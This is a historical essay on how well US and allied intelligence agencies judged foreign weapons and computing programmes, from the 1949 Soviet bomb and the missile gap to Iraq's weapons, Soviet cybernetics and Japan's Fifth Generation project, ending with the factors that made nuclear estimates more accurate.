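A nuclear explosion splits atoms into dozens of radioactive products, which the wind can carry across an ocean. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, began pressing for a system to detect these products. According to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996), Groves and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer both thought at the time that a Soviet bomb was a decade away. That September the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the job of detection to the air force.

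A Pentagon research board cut the project's $30 million request to $12 million and then to $6 million, according to *The Detection of Joe 1*, an insiders' history by Northrup and Rock that uses the American nickname for the Soviet test. The cuts probably looked sensible because the official estimates implied that there would be nothing to detect for another two years.

Weather planes flew regular routes over the north Pacific, downwind of the Soviet Union, and their crews changed a paper filter every three hours without knowing its purpose. On 3 September 1949, a filter from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 radioactive counts a minute. The Air Force had lowered the alarm level from 100 to 50 on 1 August. A second filter from the same plane gave 153. The readings set off the system's 112th alert. Natural causes had set off the previous 111.

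Technicians in Alaska measured the first filter repeatedly and reported each reading to Washington, where staff plotted the results and found that the radioactivity was fading as fresh bomb debris would. By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. At the same time, the research board ordered another budget cut, which its chairman had to reverse.

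Scientists could date the explosion because its products decay at different rates. If two products form in a known ratio R₀ and decay at rates a and b, with a the faster, their ratio after t days is R = R₀e^(−(a − b)t), so t = ln(R₀/R)/(a − b). Barium-140 loses half its atoms in about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 in about 64 days, which makes a − b roughly 0.0435 per day. If the ratio of barium to zirconium has fallen to 65% of its original value, the explosion happened about ten days earlier.

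Meteorologists traced the winds back, and the analysts placed the test in Soviet Asia between 26 and 29 August. The debris also showed that the bomb contained plutonium surrounded by ordinary uranium. British flights and rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington supported the findings, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

American agencies then began to overestimate the Soviet arsenal. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available for use against the United States. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

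### The missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957 US agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 that served as refuelling tankers. Photographs of Soviet aircraft factories from U-2 spy planes helped correct that error by 1958, but by then US officials were worrying about intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs.

Early forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were fairly good. Until 1957 the agencies expected the first operational ones in 1960 or 1961. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December the agencies forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four in 1961.

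In February 1960 the agencies approved an estimate that lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecast with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
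| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had based the forecast on how many missiles one or two factories could make. They knew the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and inferred that it would deploy the missile widely. In 1959 CIA analysts also believed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. But the SS-6 was enormous, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile.

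By April 1960 an inter-agency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and he found no sign of them. The Air Force answered that the agencies were missing the evidence, which was possible because U-2s had photographed only part of the country. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the most likely sites, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped.

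In August 1960 the Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA's director predicted 400 and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter think served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force flew the bombers and ran the land-based missiles that a large Soviet threat would justify, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Senators including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson supported the Air Force against the Eisenhower administration. But the low figure, which was nearer the truth, also suited the Army and Navy, so a vested interest does not show which side is wrong. Many officials also had an honest reason to aim high. Garthoff writes that they feared an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money.

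In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs taken that June and July showed two ICBM complexes. The agencies then cut their figure for current launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate dated 21 September and since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

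By then the lack of evidence counted against a large Soviet ICBM force, because the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were likely to put ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes. At about eight launchers per complex, a force of 200 launchers would have needed 25 complexes. If the agencies had an even chance of detecting each one, the probability of finding five or fewer would have been about 0.2%.

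The forecast improved too. The agencies now expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and there were 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250. In June 1961 it had forecast 1,450 by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

### Soviet biological weapons

Satellites were much less useful for detecting biological weapons. A tank that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccine, and an ordinary laboratory building can hide the research.

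The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and production and took effect in 1975. Around the time it signed, it started a second, larger programme that used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or hardier. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West and offered the military new weapons partly to get funding for the new science. The treaty did not provide for inspections because Soviet and American negotiators had removed verification from the British draft.

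Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian and did some civilian research. Its employees heard different cover stories depending on their clearance. At its virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 staff had the highest clearance, so a foreign agency that recruited a typical employee might have learned little.

Western governments had also largely stopped looking for biological weapons. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved specialists to other work after the United States gave up its own in 1969. President Nixon's announcement had left the impression that the American programme had failed to produce usable weapons, although it had succeeded. Davis uses "nuclear blindness" to mean the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. As late as 1979 a senior British official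 called the biological threat "nebulous".

An accident exposed part of the programme that April, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the first public report appeared in October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. A secret American assessment from early 1980, *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

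The Soviets blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He was sceptical of the American account, and in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". His doubts were understandable. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison known as yellow rain in South-East Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, found that claim unsubstantiated, which made the correct American account harder to believe.

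In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network with several thousand scientists and technicians, according to Wright's *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, and Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the cover story, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation to President Bush in February 1992. That autumn a second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, brought more detail. Meselson went to Sverdlovsk and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a result he and his colleagues published in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994).

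The American assessment of 1980 covered a single site. Biopreparat alone had about 45, and the armed forces and other ministries had more. Defectors reported that the Soviets had studied about 50 disease agents and made weapons from about a dozen, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme. American officials did not learn the full extent of a plant in Kazakhstan until a team visited in 1995. The plant could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. But defectors can exaggerate, and American analysts did not believe Alibek's later claim that the Soviets had put germs on an intercontinental missile.

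### Iraq before and after 1991

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. One of its main methods used huge electromagnets to separate the atoms by weight. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient. Western analysts were watching for purchases of parts for centrifuges, a more modern technology, and did not expect anyone to revive the old method. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and missed the secret work elsewhere on the site.

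When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. A defector described the electromagnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying them away. In August 2002 Dick Cheney, defence secretary during the war, said analysts had told him before it began that Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a bomb. He said Iraq had turned out to be perhaps within a year of one. Others estimated that Iraq would have needed longer, but few specialists disputed that the agencies had badly underestimated the programme.

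Iraq also hid its biological weapons from UN inspectors until 1995. That August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over far more information. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons after the Gulf War. He was largely right, but Western governments focused more on how long Iraq had lied.

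The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that, after the inspectors left in 1998, American agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. The agencies still made confident judgements in the October 2002 estimate.

| What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What investigators found after the invasion |
|---|---|
| Iraq probably had at least 100 tons of chemical agents, possibly 500 | No stockpile, only some old shells |
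| Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents | No such plants |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left alone, would probably have a bomb within the decade | The programme had ended in 1991 |
| Aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy were probably for centrifuges | The tubes were for rockets |

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme, and Energy Department specialists doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges.

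A commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported on the failure in March 2005. It found that analysts had assumed Iraq still had weapons, required evidence that it didn't, and explained away gaps as Iraqi deception. The claim about mobile plants came almost entirely from one Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted to lying. Analysts also saw more lorries at suspected chemical sites in 2002 and took this as a sign of growing activity, but one reason they saw more was that American satellites were photographing the sites more often.

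The commission linked these habits to 1991, when the agencies learned how much Iraq could hide. Britain's Butler review had reached a similar view in 2004, noting a tendency towards "over-reaction to previous errors" that let worst-case estimates become accepted wisdom. This fits Betts's warning that correcting one kind of mistake often encourages another.

The surprise of 1991 also damaged the inspectors' credibility. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, whose staff were back in Iraq, told the UN that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Cheney, by then vice-president, replied on television that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. The invasion began a few days later.

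Jervis is more forgiving than the inquiries, and thinks better analysis would have done no more than make the judgements less certain. He considers it reasonable to infer from Iraq's record that it was still hiding weapons. But the analysts didn't notice how much that belief shaped their reading of each new report, and they rarely asked what they should have been seeing if the weapons existed. He doubts that political pressure explains much, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made similar mistakes. The Silberman-Robb commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement under pressure, but it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. It was not authorized to examine how politicians had used the intelligence.

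### Comparing the four episodes

| Case | Signature | Assumption that filled the gap | Who gained from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Calcium shipments before the test, fallout after it | Uranium was scarce and the Soviets would need as long as the Americans had | Soviet leaders, who wanted secrecy |
| Soviet missiles | Launch sites, visible from above | The Soviets would mass-produce the missile they were testing | The US Air Force, Eisenhower's critics and, for a time, Khrushchev |
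| Soviet biological weapons | Very little until the accident | Such weapons were of little military use | The Soviet military |
| Iraq before 1991 | Large sites with an unfamiliar purpose | A new programme would use modern methods | Saddam Hussein |
| Iraq in 2002 | None, because there were no programmes | Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had before | Supporters of an invasion |

In all three misses, Western analysts or officials relied on their own countries' experience. They expected the Soviets to build a bomb at the American pace, and they neglected a kind of weapon and a way of enriching uranium that the United States had abandoned. In the false alarms, they assumed the other side would keep behaving as it had before. Outside critics could have challenged the assumptions behind both kinds of error, but only the false alarm over missiles ended with good evidence that the weapons were absent.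 Missile sites were large, and analysts knew how much of the country they had photographed. In Iraq, no photograph could have ruled out a hidden stock of chemicals, and the agencies dismissed the inspectors who could search on the ground.

The rulers who encouraged exaggeration gained little in the end. Khrushchev's boasts helped justify an American missile build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator after his capture that he had let doubts about his weapons persist because he feared Iran.

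An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a government is unlikely to have evidence of a rival's superintelligent AI comparable to the air filters that picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Some senior American officials doubted even the filter evidence. Satellites can photograph large data centres, as they did missile sites, but what the computers inside are doing is as hard to see from above as the contents of a Soviet fermenter.

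## Did governments read earlier foreign computing programmes correctly?

Fears of a missile gap ended when satellites could photograph the launch sites. Computing programmes leave less to photograph, so foreign observers have relied more on what a rival's scientists and officials announce. In the early 1960s, some American officials believed the Soviet Union was about to run its whole economy by computer, but the Soviet government never funded the plan. Twenty years later, scientists and officials in the United States and Britain feared that Japan would take over the computer industry with machines that could reason. Japan funded the work, but the technology disappointed.

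### Soviet cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed it in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the effects of its actions and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Enthusiasts thought the same mathematics could describe a nervous system, a factory and a national economy.

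*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) summarises the main history of Soviet cybernetics, written by Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at MIT. Under Stalin, the Soviet press called cybernetics a pseudo-science while the military quietly built computers. After Stalin's death, scientists revived cybernetics, partly as cover for subjects he had suppressed, such as genetics, which became "biological cybernetics". By 1961 the word covered almost any use of mathematics or computers, so a long list of cybernetics institutes was weak evidence of how much automation was under way.

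In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that named cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism. That month, Soviet scientists published a book proposing a network of regional computer centres to collect economic data and improve central planning. Newspapers began calling computers "machines of communism".

The CIA set up a branch to study the threat. On 15 October 1962 its head, John J. Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the defence secretary's house, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president, writing as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics,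 and that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole groups of industries run by "self-teaching computers".

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to assemble an expert panel, which met several times in 1963. One member was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had already compared Soviet mathematical planning to the routine work of American companies and added that nobody knew how to make good use of the mass of data the Soviets were collecting. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part, recalled that the panel had dismissed the CIA's report as "a fairy story". He joked that a more alarming answer would have brought his field all the money it could use. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, he could find only one modern automated plant, which bottled champagne.

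The panel broke up after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, and the CIA's warnings continued. In his Baltic Worlds essay, Gerovitch compares those warnings with what was happening in Moscow, at the institute responsible for the economic network, and elsewhere.

| Year of CIA report | What the analysts reported | What Gerovitch found |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were drawing up plans for the network's Moscow centre, on a site already chosen | The institute had a few rooms and no computer, and its building was finished only in the mid-1970s |
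| 1965 | Regional computer centres would be linked by 1967 | In 1967 the institute received its first computer and put it in a local high school |
| 1966 | 350 computer centres might become part of the network | Most centres had a single machine, and no network linked them |

The analysts had some of the right facts. The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) acknowledged that the network was "still at an early stage" and that Soviet industry was poor at producing computers. But it reported a "marked acceleration" in the programme as a whole. Its count of computer centres had risen from 240 to 350 in a year, and a footnote explains that the extra 110 were "built or identified" in that time. Some of them may therefore have been older centres that the CIA had only just discovered. Analysts later made a similar mistake in Iraq, where they saw more lorries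 partly because satellites were taking more pictures.

Open publications misled them in another way. In a 1964 report, the CIA judged that Soviet research on artificial intelligence was about as advanced as American work and would probably progress at least as fast. It relied mainly on Soviet scientific literature, and took the unusual freedom of discussion there as proof of how much the regime cared about the subject. This was a reasonable judgement of Soviet theory. The 1966 report praised a method of pattern recognition by Mark Ayzerman and his colleagues, which machine-learning researchers still cite as an ancestor of the "kernel methods" popular in the 1990s. But the 1964 report also predicted that Soviet engineers would probably be able to turn theory into equipment, for which journal articles were weak evidence. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers and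 the United States about 62,500.

### Why the Soviet network never got its money

Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, made the first serious proposal. He wanted a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and handle economic planning in peacetime. Gerovitch writes in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military did not want to share its facilities with civilians. When economists tried again in the mid-1960s, the defence ministry told them that it got all the money it asked for while they got none, and that if they cooperated, neither would get any.

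The most ambitious version was OGAS, the All-State Automated System, designed by the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) describes a plan to connect some 20,000 computers at major production sites through hundreds of regional centres to a hub in Moscow. It would have taken thirty years, 300,000 operators and 20 billion roubles. Glushkov presented it to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970, but the two leaders he was counting on, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a substitute that allowed computers at important sites but no network to join them.

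Historians mostly blame the ministries. Each controlled its own information, and a shared network would have exposed its mistakes and weakened its power. Benjamin Peters, who wrote a book on the project, told CaMP Anthropology that the first networks came from "cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists". The technology may also have been an obstacle, since Reynolds doubts that the computers of the time could have processed so much data.

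In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a separate computer system for each ministry, and the systems were incompatible with one another. They produced more paperwork. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) puts the number of documents circulating in the economy at about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s and 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A manager needed more than sixty signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

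CIA analysts were much more accurate in a later report on factory computing. They noted that Soviet industry had built few local networks. By then they were also considering who would lose if the plan worked, and they expected managers to resist tighter integration because it left "little room for error or obfuscation".

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981, Japanese officials and scientists announced a ten-year computing project at an international conference in Tokyo. They called it the Fifth Generation because they counted four earlier kinds of computer, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The trade ministry, MITI, opened a research institute for it in 1982, staffed largely by researchers on loan from eight electronics companies.

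The Japanese planners wanted a computer that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language, and translate between languages with 90% accuracy and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Foreign accounts put the budget at about $850 million, but the government eventually spent a little over $400 million.

The project bet on two technologies. The first was logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Aiko is Ken's parent, Ken is Yumi's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can deduce that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each such step is a logical inference. Computers of the time managed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the planners wanted between 100 million and a billion. The second was parallel hardware. A difficult question may require searching thousands of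 chains of rules, and many processors can follow different chains at once.

Foreigners had good reason to take the Japanese project seriously. An earlier MITI project had helped Japanese companies catch up in chipmaking, and by 1981 they sold most of the world's newest memory chips. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take the lead in computing, and urged a national American response. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, so he stood to gain from the alarm, though he probably believed it. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT attacked the book that year in the *New York Review of Books*, so policymakers could also have heard a sceptic.

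| Response | Money | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, 1983–93 | $600 million planned for the first five years, about $1 billion spent in all | Progress in parallel computing, vision and speech, but not the general machine intelligence it sought |
| MCC, a research consortium of American computer and chip companies, founded in 1982 | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from members | Some useful research, but members drifted away and the board voted to close it in 2000 |
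| Alvey Programme, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million | Closer ties between universities and companies, but no revival of the British computer industry |

MCC's first head was Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director who had just retired as the CIA's deputy director. But the alarm over Japan came mainly from scientists and industry, and intelligence agencies played a much smaller part in it than they had in the cybernetics scare.

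By 1992 the Japanese institute had built parallel machines that could perform more than 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of its target range. It demonstrated programs for legal reasoning, genetics and the board game Go, but nothing close to the computer that planners had promised, which would converse and translate. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that few customers wanted a special machine for logic, and Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in selling one. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The bigger error was probably relying on programmers to write down the rules by hand, since most later progress in translation and speech came from programs that learned from large amounts of data.

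### From an announcement to a working machine

In both cases, foreign observers treated an announced plan as evidence of what the country could do. A plan indicates what a country intends, and sometimes only weakly. To turn it into a capability, someone has to fund and build the technology, and it has to work well enough for people to use.

The Soviet plan failed at the first of these steps. CIA analysts mistook the enthusiasm of cyberneticians, who were lobbying the government for money and influence, for government policy. The budget, the institute's premises and its lack of a computer would have been better evidence than the Party programme, but they were harder to discover from abroad.

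Better spying in Japan would have added little. The planners had published their aims and invited foreigners to hear them, and the funding was genuine. Outsiders needed to judge whether logic programming would lead to general intelligence, and nobody in Tokyo knew that either. Many American experts shared the Japanese faith in the approach, so consulting more of them might not have helped.

MITI's success with chips also made its next project, the Fifth Generation, look more likely to succeed than it was. Chipmaking had a known target because American companies had shown what was possible, whereas the Fifth Generation was attempting something nobody had done. The same distinction matters when reading Chinese government plans for AI today.

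### Was the response worth having anyway?

Defenders of these programmes can reply that computing research was a good investment whether or not the foreign threat was real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme costs $600 million and would be worth $900 million if the threat is real and $400 million if it is not. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the programme is worth paying for when 900p + 400(1 − p) is more than 600, so p must be above 40%. If the research would be worth $700 million even without a threat, the government should pay for it at any value of p. This defence can justify the spending without an estimate of the threat, but it doesn't excuse getting that estimate wrong.

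It is doubtful that the cybernetics scare benefited the United States. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, generously funded artificial intelligence and the work that led to ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Reynolds writes that rumours of Soviet ambitions made the United States redouble its efforts on the network. But J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the funding, had published his idea of linking computer centres in 1960, and he joined ARPA in the month Schlesinger wrote his memo. In Baltic Worlds, Gerovitch makes the more modest claim that the scare drew officials' attention to how people and machines work together. The scare also made cybernetics politically suspect in America. Heinz von Foerster, a leading researcher in the field, recalled that funders "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could".

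The case for the response to Japan is stronger. Strategic Computing helped pay for early self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University and for some of the first large parallel computers. DARPA's wider AI research also led to DART, a program that planned military transport during the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid its thirty years of spending on AI. This is the funder's own assessment. The Japanese project helped DARPA persuade Congress, but DARPA might have backed much of this work without it.

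Alarm about Japan also influenced which research governments funded. American and British planners put expert systems near the centre of their programmes, as the Japanese had done with logic programming. The commercial market for special AI computers collapsed in 1987. DARPA then cut its AI spending sharply, and researchers who had promised to match Japan found it harder to get money for other approaches.

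## What makes government knowledge of a technology more accurate?

The Soviet and Japanese computing scares are too few and too different to show what makes an estimate accurate. The record on nuclear weapons is longer, and most attempts to explain accuracy rely on it.

### Learning from error

American agencies were right about foreign governments' nuclear intentions 39% of the time in 1957 and 92% of the time in 1960. Miller thinks they learned from their early failures, and they had a procedure for doing so. Rules drafted in 1955 required agencies revising an estimate to submit a critique of the old one. The Board of National Estimates, which supervised the drafting of estimates, combined the critiques into a "validity study". By Marchio's count, the agencies completed nearly 150 of these studies by 1962, including a 1960 review of the 1958 estimate of which countries would build nuclear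 weapons.

The reviewers doubted how much anyone could learn this way. In 1958 Abbot Smith, the Board's deputy head, reviewed eight years of estimates on the Soviet Union and found three serious errors. The agencies had failed to foresee the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955, and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. Smith blamed "our disinclination to foresee or to recognize change", but he found no recurring fault that he thought analysts could correct. The studies stopped around 1962, to the relief of Smith's chief, Sherman Kent.

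Miller's detailed example is Sweden. Its military commander argued publicly for a Swedish bomb in 1954, and the government put off the decision for years before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Miller's *Online Appendix* counts thirteen testable American judgements about Sweden. Two were wrong, both from 1957–58, when the agencies mistakenly thought Sweden intended to build nuclear weapons. Every judgement from 1960 on was right.

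The agencies improved mainly on countries they had identified as intelligence targets in 1958. Their Brier score for those countries fell from 0.52, twice as bad as always giving a 50% probability, to 0.065. After allowing for alliances, rivalries and other differences between countries, Miller found that judgements about the targets were 70 percentage points more likely to be right in the 1960s. The gain for other countries was 14 points, which could be due to chance.

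This pattern makes it less clear that analysts improved by learning from their errors. The estimates usually looked ten years ahead, so in 1960 nobody could yet know whether a 1957 forecast was wrong. Analysts could see only whether a country they had described as leaning towards a bomb had taken any steps towards building one. They may have improved because they reasoned better, because they looked harder at the countries that worried them, or both.

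Miller tests several rival explanations, mostly by checking dates. Accuracy had already risen by 1960, so two of the proposed causes came too late to explain it. Agencies work harder on subjects a president asks about, and President Kennedy cared much more than Eisenhower about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but he took office in January 1961. The treaty banning most nuclear tests came in 1963.

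Turnover on the Board doesn't explain the jump either. Five of its thirteen members left between 1957 and 1958, when accuracy rose from 39% to 56%. The other eight were still there in 1960, yet accuracy had risen to 92%. Miller has no turnover records for the junior analysts, who may have mattered more.

Spy satellites were probably not the main reason the agencies' nuclear assessments became more accurate after 1958, although the United States began launching them in 1959. The first usable photographs came back only in August 1960, and the satellites mostly photographed nuclear sites in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while the agencies improved most on Japan and America's European allies. Of the satellites' targets, the agencies had assessed only China and Israel both before and after 1958, and their accuracy rose on China and fell on Israel. It is also hard to tell from a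 photograph of a reactor what a government means to do with it.

The agencies' wording had not become vaguer either, so Miller's explanation is the best available for this case, although much of the support for it comes from ruling out the others. Agencies have learned less well elsewhere. India's 1974 test and the 1991 discoveries in Iraq both led them to exaggerate afterwards. Each of those shocks concerned a single country, whereas the errors of 1957–58 involved many at once, which may have made it easier for analysts to see a general fault in their reasoning.

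### The post-mortem on Dimona

On 13 December 1960, the governing board of the US intelligence agencies asked for a report on why the agencies had not recognised Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. The agencies delivered the report on 31 January 1961, soon after Kennedy took office.

U.S. agencies received good clues about Israel's nuclear project but mishandled them. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces what happened to each clue.

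| Date | Clue | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | The head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor | Analysts assumed he meant a small reactor that an American company was supplying, and officials filed the report under general research instead of nuclear energy |
| June 1959 | Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which some reactors need | The memo got lost among middle-ranking officials, and the CIA did not see it until December 1960 |
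| July 1960 | An employee of the American company heard that the French were building a large reactor near Beersheba | The CIA drafted technical questions, which went to embassies marked as routine |

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) concluded that the agencies had enough evidence available to understand Israel's intentions at least a year earlier, and blamed poor communication and analysis for the delay. Cohen and Burr mention other theories, such as that officials sympathetic to Israel held reports back or that Eisenhower chose not to look.

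The committee recommended more collection, more sharing between agencies and better reporting on why governments might want nuclear weapons. This was sensible advice, but it can't have caused an improvement that had already happened by 1960. It did not settle the Israeli question either. A report from December 1960 had correctly said that Dimona would include a plant for extracting plutonium, which a country needs to make bombs from reactor fuel. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found that every later American report they know of treated the point as unsettled until the late 1960s.

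### Inspectors, suppliers and visitors

Bollfrass reported in Good Authority that intelligence estimates tended to be better where international inspections were stricter. Even inspections limited to a country's declared nuclear material make secret work harder to hide, because the country must keep the people, equipment and fuel for that work away from inspected sites. Intelligence agencies also use what inspectors find. After India's 1974 nuclear test, for example, British analysts closely followed inspection data on individual Indian facilities.

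The correlation between inspections and accurate assessments probably overstates what inspections can do. Governments that want a bomb have good reason to refuse the strictest inspections, so the countries that accept them may simply be easier to judge. Refusal can also inform analysts. India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped them see that it was keeping a weapons option open, though not when it would use that option.

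Trusting a country's promises can also mislead governments. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, the assumption that India would not use foreign-supplied technology in an explosion persisted even though India said openly that an underground "peaceful" explosion would break neither the test ban treaty nor its supply agreements.

Visits are weaker evidence than inspections if the host controls what the visitors see. American scientists began visiting Dimona in 1961 and did not find the plutonium plant, which Israel had hidden underground. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked there, described it to the London *Sunday Times*. A former head of France's atomic programme then confirmed that Dimona had been a weapons complex from the start, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. However, Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*,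 writes that American agencies had considerable evidence that Israel had repeatedly deceived the inspectors.

Bollfrass found that agencies judged import-heavy nuclear programmes less accurately, even though imports leave contracts and shipping records that should help agencies track them. British and American intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan when he began buying nuclear equipment abroad for Pakistan, but they still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

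A country that supplies a technology may learn more about the buyer's work than other countries do. West Germany sold Argentina its first nuclear power reactor and exchanged staff with it, and West German intelligence understood Argentina's nuclear industry well despite having far weaker spying abilities than the United States. But a supplier mainly learns about what it has sold. In July 1985, the West German service reported on Argentina's nuclear work without mentioning a uranium plant that Argentina had kept secret until announcing it in 1983.

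Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on large and complex programmes, including those that produced nuclear energy. Miller found weak evidence of the opposite, with agencies about 10 percentage points more likely to be right about countries with nuclear power programmes. But Miller scored only judgements about what governments wanted, while Bollfrass also scored judgements about how far programmes had got, and analysts have more to misjudge in a large programme.

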